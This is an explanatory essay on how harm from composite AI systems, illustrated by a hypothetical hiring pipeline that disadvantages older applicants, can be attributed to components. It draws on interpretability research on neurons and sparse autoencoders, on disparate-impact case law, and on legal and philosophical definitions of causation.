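# When harmful behavior of a composite AI system can be attributed to one component

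## Composite AI systems and the question of which part caused the harm

A composite AI system produces its output through several parts acting together. These may be parts of a single model, as in every large language model, or separate models, software tools and people who pass work to one another, as in most products that contain a large language model. When such a system causes harm, engineers, regulators and courts usually want to identify the part responsible. Sometimes they can, but in other cases the harm comes from how the parts work together, and no single part is responsible. Attribution means determining whether one part is at fault and, if so, which one.

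In a hypothetical hiring system, a parser, a program that turns free text into fixed fields, extracts each applicant's jobs, dates and skills from their résumé. A scoring model compares those fields with the job description and scores each applicant. An assistant model receives the resulting ranking, writes a few lines on each applicant and suggests whom to interview. A recruiter reads the notes and decides. After a year, the employer reviews its records and finds that the system has rejected older applicants more often than younger ones with similar qualifications. Nobody intended this, and no field in the system records age.

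Any of the four could be the source of the harm. The parser might misread "1989–present" as a job that ended in 1989, which would hurt people who have stayed with one employer for decades. The scoring model might have learned from the employer's past choices to associate long careers with rejection. The assistant might describe people with thirty years' experience as overqualified, or the recruiter might think so independently. In each of these cases, one component (any part that someone singles out for testing or blame) causes the harm alone. In an interaction, the harm depends on two components together and can't be attributed to either alone. For example, the parser might correctly extract graduation years, which is harmless in itself, and the scoring model might mark down early years, which it could not do if the parser left them out. Components can also be redundant. If the scoring model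 and the assistant would each screen out the same people, replacing either one changes nothing, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would clear both.

The hiring system is a pipeline, in which the output of one component is the input of the next. *SETA* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for locating faults in such systems, warns that checking the components in order and blaming the first whose output looks wrong can mislead. An early component may pass on a subtle error that breaks none of the rules engineers check it against, and the visible failure then appears further down. The misread date is an error of this sort. Because "1989" is a valid entry in a date field, the low score is the first output that looks wrong, and an investigator using this approach would blame the scoring model even though it responded sensibly to a false record.

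*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 incidents from working systems into 23 types of failure, organized by the boundaries where components interact, and concluded that these systems fail in ways their individual components do not. If that is right, an employer that tests the parser, the scoring model and the assistant separately and finds each acceptable has not yet shown that the hiring system as a whole is acceptable.

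### The same question inside one model

If the investigation does conclude that the scoring model caused the harm, the employer could replace it. But engineers who want to repair the model, or to know whether its replacement will have the same fault, still have to work out which part within the model was responsible.

Suppose too that the scoring model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel shared by the model's components, each of which reads from the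 stream, performs a computation and adds its result back. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into an output, which for a chatbot is a prediction of the next token and for the hiring system would be a score.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, so a head could carry a graduation year to the position where the model evaluates the applicant. The multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can refer to any single number in a network's activity, but uses it only for a unit in the middle of the multilayer perceptron. A neuron in this sense adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it responds to its input.

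An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component produces for a particular input. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every résumé, while the activations change with each one.

The last term, a direction in activation space, is less concrete. Each possible list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with very many dimensions, and moving in one direction through that space changes many of the numbers at once, in fixed proportions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models compute their outputs, hold that meaningful directions, which they call features, organize the residual stream. One direction in the scoring model might track how long ago an applicant's career began, although nobody designed the model to do this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical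 text on deep learning, distinguishes heads and neurons, which are part of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. An engineer can find a given neuron by its position in the network, but must show that the model uses a direction for "length of career" before blaming it.

A component's share of a bad score can't always be read off from what it adds to the shared stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses heads and neurons as its basic units for experiments and writes the contribution of each as an addition to that stream. The effects of these contributions need not add up, because later components take the total as input and do not respond to it in simple proportion. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists some of the complications in real models, such as the rescaling of vectors between steps and the function by which a head divides its attention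 among positions. As with the parser and the scoring model, the effect of one part may therefore depend on another, so that one neuron's addition lowers an applicant's score a good deal when a second neuron is also active and hardly at all when it is not.

The two scales do differ in what an investigator can read and change. An investigator can read the parsed fields, the score and the assistant's note that pass between the stages of the pipeline. The model contains only numbers inside, and someone has to work out what they mean. But an engineer with access to the model can rerun it on the same résumé and change any of those numbers during the run, which nobody can do with the recruiter.

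### Repair, prediction and liability

People want attributions for different reasons, and evidence good enough for one purpose may be of little use for another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers the operation of AI systems that write software, observes that an attribution determines which component engineers repair and sometimes who is held responsible for the failure. A third use, prediction, falls between those two.

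An engineer who wants to repair the hiring system needs to know what change would stop the harm and leave the rest working. The usual way to find out in a pipeline is replay, which means running a recorded case again with one element changed. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for improving customer-service agents by learning from their failures, uses replay where feasible and varies the model, its written instructions and its tools independently. This testing is needed because a failure soon after a change in the instructions is only weak evidence that the change caused it. When replay cannot isolate a cause, *CARE* keeps a label of "unknown" or of several causes, to avoid training a model to work around a broken tool. In the hiring system, that mistake would be training the scoring model to stop penalizing old end dates because the parser garbles them. The gap might close for a while,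 but the model would misjudge people as soon as someone fixed the parser.

However, fixing a problem does not always require knowing where it originated. The employer might narrow the gap by having the recruiter also read a sample of the applicants the ranking placed low. That could be a good remedy even if the recruiter did not contribute to the problem.

Prediction needs broader evidence. The employer may want to know whether the gap will appear among next year's applicants, in another department, or after an upgrade to the assistant. Replaying last year's cases answers only part of this, because it covers just the résumés and combinations of components that someone has already run. Statistical association can help, and *SETA* includes a measure of how strongly each component's failures are associated with failures of the whole system. As long as the system and its applicants stay much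 the same, this association can support a forecast even if the component's failures are a symptom rather than a cause. Once someone replaces a component, the forecast's accuracy depends on the causal account behind it.

Liability concerns harm that particular people have already suffered, and it depends on who had a duty to prevent that harm as well as on what caused it. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a method for auditing teams of AI agents, gives some evidence of how much duties matter. Its test pipeline solved mathematics problems with a planner, three solvers, a component that combined their answers and a verifier, and the combining component had an explicit duty. Without information about duties, the method had an error of 0.408 in assigning responsibility, the same as an existing technique that scores one component at a time. *AUDITA* attributes its advantage over rival methods to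 the duty information. That result is partly built in, because the answer key also took duties into account, so a method that ignored them was bound to score worse. Still, the key reasonably reflects how people judge responsibility. For example, a recruiter whose job included checking the ranking for bias may have to answer for a gap that began in the parser.

An engineer can classify a failure as "unknown", as *CARE* allows, but a court has to decide for one side or the other, so it needs a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

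### The legal form of the question

In American law, an employer can be liable for the pattern in the example without intending harm. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face may be unlawful if it falls disproportionately on a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a modern claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. First, the claimant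 must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

In a composite system, it is hard to identify the "particular employment practice" at issue, which could be the parser, the scoring model, the assistant, the recruiter's habits or the whole arrangement. Title VII ordinarily requires the claimant to show that each challenged practice causes the disparity. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), allows one exception. If the claimant can demonstrate that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", a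 court may treat the process as one practice. This is close to the engineer's question of whether components are separable, meaning that one can state the effect of each without saying which others are present. Neither the components in the graduation-year example nor the pair of neurons are separable in this sense.

The older applicants in the example are in a harder position. Title VII covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but age falls under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which does not contain the exception. If the hiring system had instead rejected women more often than men, the claimants could at least have argued that its parts were inseparable. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years' service. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that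 the age statute allows disparate-impact claims, but the officers lost. According to the law firm Littler, they had not identified any specific test, requirement or practice within the plan that harmed older workers.

The federal government now opposes much of this law. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's long-standing approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional, and that claimants must show, from the first pleading onward, that the challenged practice rather than another practice caused the disparity. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The stricter causation requirement would be hardest to meet in claims about systems with many parts.

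One such claim is already in court in *Mobley v. Workday*, where job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminates by race, age and disability, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's filings of November 2026. Workday argues that the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. It also argues that each customer switches the features on and configures them, and that recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions. In May 2025, the court had provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a group action. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, it accepted that the applicants had sufficiently alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's "AI recommendation system". The law firm Seyfarth notes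 in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the court used this term for most of its opinion without defining it. Neither Workday's description nor the court's is a finding about how the software works. The judge will hear Workday's objections in March 2027.

The dispute depends on two questions that arise for any composite system that does harm. The first is whether the part can be isolated, so that its effect can be stated and tested. The second is who must prove that it can or cannot be isolated. The party with this burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. An applicant with a rejection e-mail has never seen the parsed fields, the score or the assistant's note. If the applicant must separate the parts, the claim may fail because the applicant has no access to them, whatever the parts did.

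## What counts as a component

A finding that one component caused a harm depends on what is listed as a component, and two lists based on the same facts can lead to different findings. Workday and the applicants suing it, for example, disagree first about whether the software is three features or one system, and then about what it did.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a way to tell real parts from arbitrary ones in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon's parts are groups of elements that interact strongly with one another and only weakly with anything outside the group. In one of his examples, a building has good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out quickly, but the rooms take much longer to reach a common temperature. For the first hour or so, someone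 could predict a cubicle's temperature from the rest of its room alone. Over days, the other rooms also matter, but only through their average temperatures. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable.

In a nearly decomposable system, an investigator can study one part and ignore the others with only a small error. The hiring system is not nearly decomposable for this harm, even though the parser and the scoring model have separate code, may come from different companies, and share only a few fields. One of those fields, graduation year, is enough to make the harm depend on both components. An engineer could perhaps still treat them as separate when studying most other harms.

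### One set of layoffs, divided two ways

Courts have faced the same difficulty in cases that don't involve software. In *Davis v. District of Columbia* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered layoffs in 2010 at the city's Child and Family Services Agency. After budget cuts, the agency could have met its target by reducing its full-time posts from 892 to 840. Instead it dismissed 115 people, more than twice as many as necessary, and then hired several dozen new ones. Of those dismissed, 107 (93 percent) were African American, compared with 73.4 percent of the agency's workforce, according to the court.

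Most of the dismissed employees were social service assistants or social worker associates, two jobs that supported social workers. The agency abolished both jobs and dismissed everyone in them, about 70 people, 67 of them African American. The other 45 dismissed employees, 40 of them African American, held posts elsewhere in the agency, and the District said its managers had chosen those posts without any uniform criterion. The agency also created a replacement job, family support worker, which required a bachelor's degree. Forty-seven former employees sued, and their race claims under Title VII reached the appeals court.

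The plaintiffs' expert, Paige Munro, treated the agency as one unit. Munro's staff list had 832 people, about 689 of them African American (82.8 percent, a higher share than the appeals court gave). The agency had dismissed 107 of those 689 (15.5 percent) and 8 of the other 143 (5.6 percent). Munro found that chance was very unlikely to explain the difference.

The District's expert, Stephen Bronars, objected that this comparison assumes every employee had the same risk of dismissal. He treated the layoffs as seven sets of decisions, one for each job or division that lost people, and asked whether African Americans had fared worse than their colleagues within each set. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 2017 ruling in *Davis v. District of Columbia*, race-neutral selection within the seven sets would have led to 105.21 African American dismissals, compared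 with the actual 107. The difference was not statistically significant.

### How a division can make an effect vanish

Bronars could have reached this result without an arithmetical error. Suppose an agency has two departments of 50 people each, the first with 45 African American employees and 5 white ones, and the second with the reverse. If the agency closes the first department, it dismisses 90 percent of its African American employees and 10 percent of its white employees. But an analyst who compares people only within departments finds no disparity, because everyone in the first department was dismissed and no one in the second was. Whenever an employer dismisses a whole group, the expected number of African American dismissals in that group equals the actual number, whatever the group's racial makeup.

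The real layoffs work the same way. If the 115 dismissals had matched the makeup of Munro's staff list, about 95.2 of them would have been of African Americans. The actual number was 11.8 higher, and that excess has two parts:

excess across the agency = excess within the sets + excess from the choice of sets

11.8 ≈ 1.8 + 10.0

The 1.8 is Bronars's figure, 107 minus 105.21. The 10.0 is 105.21 minus 95.2, and arises because the agency made its cuts in places where African Americans were a larger share of the staff than in the agency as a whole. The split is approximate because Bronars left out 30 finance employees who reported to another office. About 85 percent of the excess therefore came from the decision about where to cut. Bronars's comparison could not detect that part because the decision defined the sets.

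Munro added that small sets make a significant result harder to reach, and that a set whose members are all African American can never show a disparity. Bronars replied that he had combined the seven sets before testing for significance, and that a small sample was no reason to assume equal risk. His objection to assuming equal risk had merit. The District argued that a court-approved plan for its child welfare services prevented the agency from abolishing the posts of social workers who carried cases. If some posts were never at risk, including them in the comparison attributes to the agency a choice it did not have.

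An auditor of the hiring system could unintentionally repeat Bronars's result. Suppose the auditor groups applicants by the end date that the parser recorded for their last job, then compares older and younger people within each group. The scoring model may treat them alike, because it penalizes everyone whose last job appears to have ended in 1989. But many people are in that group only because the parser misread a long career. The auditor would be right to clear the scoring model, but applying the result to the whole pipeline would also clear the parser, which nobody had tested.

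### What the courts decided

In 2017 the trial judge ruled for the District without considering the statistics because, in his view, a layoff in general is not a "particular employment practice". The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling two to one. The majority found two practices the plaintiffs could challenge: the choice to eliminate the two job categories, and the decision to let managers pick posts elsewhere by their own judgment. A separate challenge to the degree requirement failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence about the pool of qualified applicants.

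On appeal, the majority did not decide between the two experts' statistics or say whether Munro's figures were enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. It said that agency-wide figures were relevant to that step, and it criticized a premise of the analysis by Bronars, the District's expert. By excluding the abolished jobs, Bronars had presumed that the agency had good reason to abolish them, which the District would have to prove at the second step. The District conceded as much at oral argument.

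Judge Katsas dissented on this issue. He argued that the plaintiffs had attacked the layoffs as a whole, had repeatedly denied that the agency targeted particular jobs, and could not switch to a narrower challenge on appeal. He wrote that the layoffs as a whole were not a particular practice, citing among other cases *Davis v. Cintas Corp.* (2013), in which another appeals court refused to treat an entire hiring system as one. The plaintiffs also had not tried in the trial court to show that the elements of the process could not be separated. Katsas thought that the choice of practice would also change the evidence. Each practice would need its own statistical analysis, and a challenge to the abolition of the two jobs would make the agency-wide figures irrelevant.

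When the case returned to the trial court, the judge accepted the agency-wide figures as enough for the first step. In *Davis v. District of Columbia* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned that one can measure the effect of cutting some posts only by comparing them with the posts that survived, whether the cuts count as one practice or two. This is close to Simon's test, since the layoffs shared a budget and a director, and sparing one post could put another at risk. The judge also held, for that stage of the case, that the plaintiffs had shown the two practices were inseparable, even though Munro had said the 57 social service assistants would be an adequate sample by themselves. The District did not rely on Bronars in this round, so the judge did not have to choose between the experts.

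The District won in February 2024. By then it had produced evidence of how the agency made its decisions, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia no longer considered agency-wide statistics the best way to assess them. Reorganizations accounted for all but 19 of the dismissals. But the judge ruled against the plaintiffs on other grounds, finding that the District had shown business necessity for both practices and that the plaintiffs had proposed no specific alternative. He added that they might no longer be able to show a disparity in the posts that managers had selected individually. Munro's own staff list suggests that much of the disparity came from the abolished jobs. Without the 70 people who held them, the dismissal rates are about 6.4 percent for African Americans and 3.6 percent for others, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is below Bronars's significance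 threshold of two.

### Units inside a model

A model's architecture divides it into parts such as attention heads and neurons, and researchers first hoped that these would serve as the basic units. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic concluded that features, which correspond to linear combinations of many neurons' activations, were better units.

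A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that an engineer trains on the activations at one place in the model. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength, zero or positive, of that direction on the current input. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once, so most strengths are zero for any given input. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers hope that latents match the variables the model uses, but the engineer has to set m, the number of latents, before training.

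That number affects what the engineer finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the method yields units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They compared eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. When they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained autoencoders on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary and found that many latents in large dictionaries were not atomic. One that represented Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

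Their simplest example is a hypothetical model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and each shape, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for every combination, and use only one to describe the blue square. Training rewards using few latents at a time, so it favors the nine combinations even though they contain no new information.

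The choice of dictionary can therefore turn an interaction into a single cause. Suppose the scoring model marks down applicants who have both a long career and a technical job, but not those with only one. With a small dictionary, one latent tracks long careers and another tracks technical jobs, and the harm comes from their interaction rather than from either alone. A larger dictionary might contain a latent for long-serving technicians. An investigator who removed it could find that the harm disappeared and report one responsible component, even though the model and its treatment of applicants would be the same in both cases. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and suggest trying several to see which suits the task. An attribution to a latent should at least state the dictionary's size, and it is more credible if it holds at other sizes.

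### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid this problem because the architecture fixes the list, so two investigators of the same model will start with the same units. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Much of the early evidence against neurons came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, Cammarata found that 99 to 100 percent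 of them were.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), adds that only a few neurons matter at a time. They tested a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent.

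The figure of 320 neurons comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Someone investigating a large model would therefore have far more neurons to consider for each token.

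A neuron's label may also cover only part of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. Most of the effect of a neuron that responds most strongly to graduation years could therefore come from its responses to other inputs. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that other researchers doubt the larger argument. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' internal processes.

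Cammarata may well be right that most neurons have one main function, which would make them easier to name without making them separable. Simon's test concerns how strongly parts affect one another, and we can't determine that from a list of what each neuron responds to. The two neurons in the earlier example could each have a clear meaning and still interact.

### Divisions for repair and for liability

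To repair a system, an engineer needs parts that can be changed independently. The parser is such a part if the scoring model works properly once the dates are correct. If the scoring model learned from years of garbled dates, correcting the parser alone could produce new errors, so the two count as one component for repair. The same applies inside a model. An engineer can weaken a latent for long careers, but the model may also use it to credit experience in jobs where experience matters. Dividing a system more finely doesn't necessarily help if each smaller part has several functions that the engineer wants to keep.

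For liability, it matters more whether someone chose the part. Title VII concerns a practice that an employer "uses", and both practices the majority identified in *Davis* were decisions made by people. Nobody decided that the scoring model should have a direction for length of career, so a finding that this direction caused the harm does not by itself identify an employment practice. People did decide to train the model on the employer's past choices, to buy it, and to reject applicants below a certain score. A court would look to one of those decisions, even if an engineer might repair the system by changing the direction.

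By this standard, Workday's division into three features has some force if customers choose each one separately, but much less if most accept a package that Workday put together. Company descriptions alone aren't enough to establish which is true. In *Davis*, Bronars relied on an agency official's declaration for the unequal risks behind his seven sets. The official signed it the day before Bronars signed his report, more than three years after the layoffs.

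## What it means for one component to cause an outcome

After settling on a list of components, an investigator still has to decide what would make one of them the cause of a harm. Legal scholars and computer scientists have developed several definitions. These agree when one component fails and the others work, but they can disagree when components duplicate one another or when one acts before another can.

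### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Robertson (2009) describes how a court applies it. The court imagines the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, changes nothing else, and asks whether the plaintiff would probably have escaped the injury. For the parser that misread "1989–present", the right comparison is a parser that reads the date correctly. Imagining no parser at all would be a mistake, because the scoring model would then have nothing to score. (Engineers who remove parts of a model also have to choose what to put in their place.)

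An outcome can have several but-for causes. If the parser extracts a graduation year and the scoring model penalizes it, each is a but-for cause of the low score, because correcting either would have prevented it. The but-for test is harder to apply to three variants of the hiring system.

The first involves redundancy. Suppose the recruiter interviews only people who have both a high score and a favorable note. An applicant with thirty years' experience gets a low score, and the assistant independently describes her as overqualified in its note. Improving only the score or only the note would not have got her an interview, so neither is a but-for cause of her rejection, although together they fully explain it.

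In a case of preemption, one potential cause acts before another can. Suppose the employer passes only applicants who score above a cutoff to the assistant. The applicant scores below it, so the system rejects her and the assistant never receives her application. If it had, it would have labeled her overqualified and the recruiter would have turned her down. Most people would say that the low score caused the rejection, but it fails the but-for test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses the standard example in philosophy, in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle a moment before Billy's would have.

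An omission raises the opposite problem. Suppose the recruiter is responsible for rereading the applications that the system ranked low, but doesn't do so one week. A second reading of one application would have led to an interview, so the omission is a but-for cause of the applicant not getting one. But a second reading by any colleague would also have led to an interview, so each colleague's failure to reread the application is a but-for cause too. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a similar case, in which a doctor forgets to treat his patient, and 99 other doctors in the hospital, who aren't assigned to the patient, don't treat him either.

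### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. He counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means the condition belonged to a set of conditions that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work on the subject, though they also criticized it.

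The test can identify a cause even when another cause would have produced the same outcome. The low score and the recruiter's rule of rejecting anyone with a low score were together sufficient for the rejection, but the rule alone was not, so the low score is a cause. The note is a cause for the same reason. The recruiter's omission is also a cause, because a low score leads to rejection only if nobody corrects it. Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that an omission usually contributes this way, through the failure of a process that would have prevented the result.

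Preemption is more difficult. The assistant was disposed to call the applicant overqualified, and the recruiter would have rejected anyone the assistant described that way. Were those two facts sufficient for her rejection? Wright considered the same problem in a case where Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright answered that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. By analogy, the assistant's disposition would be a cause only if the assistant had received the application.

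Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking were sufficient for Pamela's death without this extra condition. Either she was alive when the poison took effect, in which case it killed her, or she was already dead. Similarly, if the applicant's application reached the assistant, the note would have led to its rejection, and if it did not, her score had already led to its rejection. The assistant's disposition therefore guaranteed that she would be rejected, even though it did not cause the rejection.

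Wright can reply that he means something narrower by "sufficient". In *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (1987), he ties the word to causal laws, each of which lists the conditions that are together just enough to produce a result. A condition counts as a cause only if everything on the list occurred in the particular case. A rejection by that route required a note from the assistant, and the assistant never wrote one. This seems the right way to exclude the assistant, but it requires knowing how the rejection came about. Halpern also complains that Wright never defines a causal law or says when one is relevant.

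Causal models, which specify how each variable depends on the others, can fill that gap. Halpern (2008) used them in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* to build a definition based on NESS. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) also argues that such models can express the test correctly, although Wright himself is skeptical of them.

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, treat the but-for test as a special case of NESS that works only when an outcome has no surplus causes. Some lawyers would rather keep the but-for test. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that looser tests let courts find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it.

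Under NESS, a component can be a cause even when changing it alone would have made no difference. Suppose eleven models vote on each applicant, and all eleven vote to reject someone. Any six votes were enough, so each vote was a necessary element of some sufficient set of six, even though no single vote was sufficient and the applicant would still have been rejected if one had changed. Weigand's concern about this is reasonable when a defendant's contribution is tiny. But under the but-for test, a 6–5 rejection has six causes among the votes and a unanimous one has none, which is hard to accept as a general rule.

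### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The definition applies to a causal model, which consists of variables and an equation for each one that computes its value from the others. In the redundant case, let S = 1 stand for a low score, N = 1 for an unfavorable note and R = 1 for rejection. Then R = max(S, N), so either a low score or an unfavorable note is enough for rejection.

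Under the modified definition, X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. For some set W of other variables, possibly empty, and some other value x′, the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

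When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The condition extends that test by letting an investigator hold other variables fixed. The earlier versions also let an investigator set those variables to values they never had.

In the redundant case, changing only the score or only the note doesn't prevent the rejection, whatever else stays fixed, but changing both does. The cause is therefore the pair, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". If rejection had required both a low score and a bad note, each would have been a cause by itself. The modified definition thus distinguishes redundant components from components that are both required, whereas the two earlier versions classify all of them as causes.

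To model preemption, we need one more variable, D, which equals 1 if the assistant would write an unfavorable note on receiving the application. It actually writes one (N = 1) only if D = 1 and S = 0. In the case described, S = 1, D = 1, N = 0 and R = 1. If we hold N at its actual value of 0 and change S to 0, the rejection disappears, so the low score is a cause. Changing D to 0 does not prevent the rejection, because the low score is still there, so the assistant's disposition is not a cause.

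This result depends on a variable that records whether the assistant wrote the note. Without it, preemption and redundancy would look the same in the model. Halpern compares such variables to court evidence of which side a bullet entered from, which can show who fired the fatal shot. In a pipeline, a log of which applications the assistant received could serve the same purpose.

The recruiter's failure to reread is a but-for cause and so an actual cause. An investigator can avoid counting the colleagues as causes by leaving them out of the model. Halpern also describes a more principled solution, developed with Christopher Hitchcock, which requires the imagined alternative to be at least as normal as what happened. It is normal for a recruiter to do an assigned check and unusual for a colleague to do it unasked. What counts as normal can depend on frequency, moral rules, conventions and legal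 standards. Halpern admits that this gives whoever builds the model more room to dismiss an unwelcome cause.

In another example from Halpern's 2015 paper, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Which company is a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. If it takes 80, only company A is a cause, although Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor too. Similarly, a recruiter could change which components caused a rejection by raising or lowering the score needed for an interview.

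All these answers depend on the model used. Halpern considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model better describes the facts. But small additions to a model can change the result. If someone adds variables to the redundant case that record whether the applicant failed on her score alone, on her note alone or on both, the low score and the note each become full causes. Halpern defends this result by arguing that including such variables shows that we care how the rejection came about, as well as whether it did. Enno Fischer cautions in *Broken brakes and dreaming drivers* (2024) that definitions of this kind can help the law only if someone can supply suitable models of legal cases. Engineers can test the equations for software by rerunning it, but they can't test the equation for the recruiter that way.

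The size of the system is another obstacle. With 20 other variables, there are more than a million sets W an investigator might hold fixed, and a large language model has far more neurons than that. Halpern proved that deciding whether the value of a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

### Degrees of responsibility

A definition that only separates causes from non-causes, and counts every vote for the winning side as a cause, treats a unanimous vote and a close one alike. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that distinguishes the two cases. A cause has degree of responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause in the but-for sense. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. They based the measure on the original Halpern–Pearl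 definition, under which each redundant component is a cause in its own right.

If all eleven models reject an applicant, five others must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each vote has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 rejection, each of the six votes to reject has degree 1. The low score and the unfavorable note in the redundant case each have degree 1/2, because each becomes decisive after one other change. The recruiter's omission has degree 1.

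In the preemption case the assistant has degree 0, but the score's degree depends on which alternatives we accept. If we hold N at 0, the low score becomes decisive with no other change, so its degree is 1. But this means imagining an assistant that receives the application, is disposed to write a bad note and doesn't write it. If that seems too artificial, we have to change the assistant's disposition instead, and the score's degree falls to 1/2.

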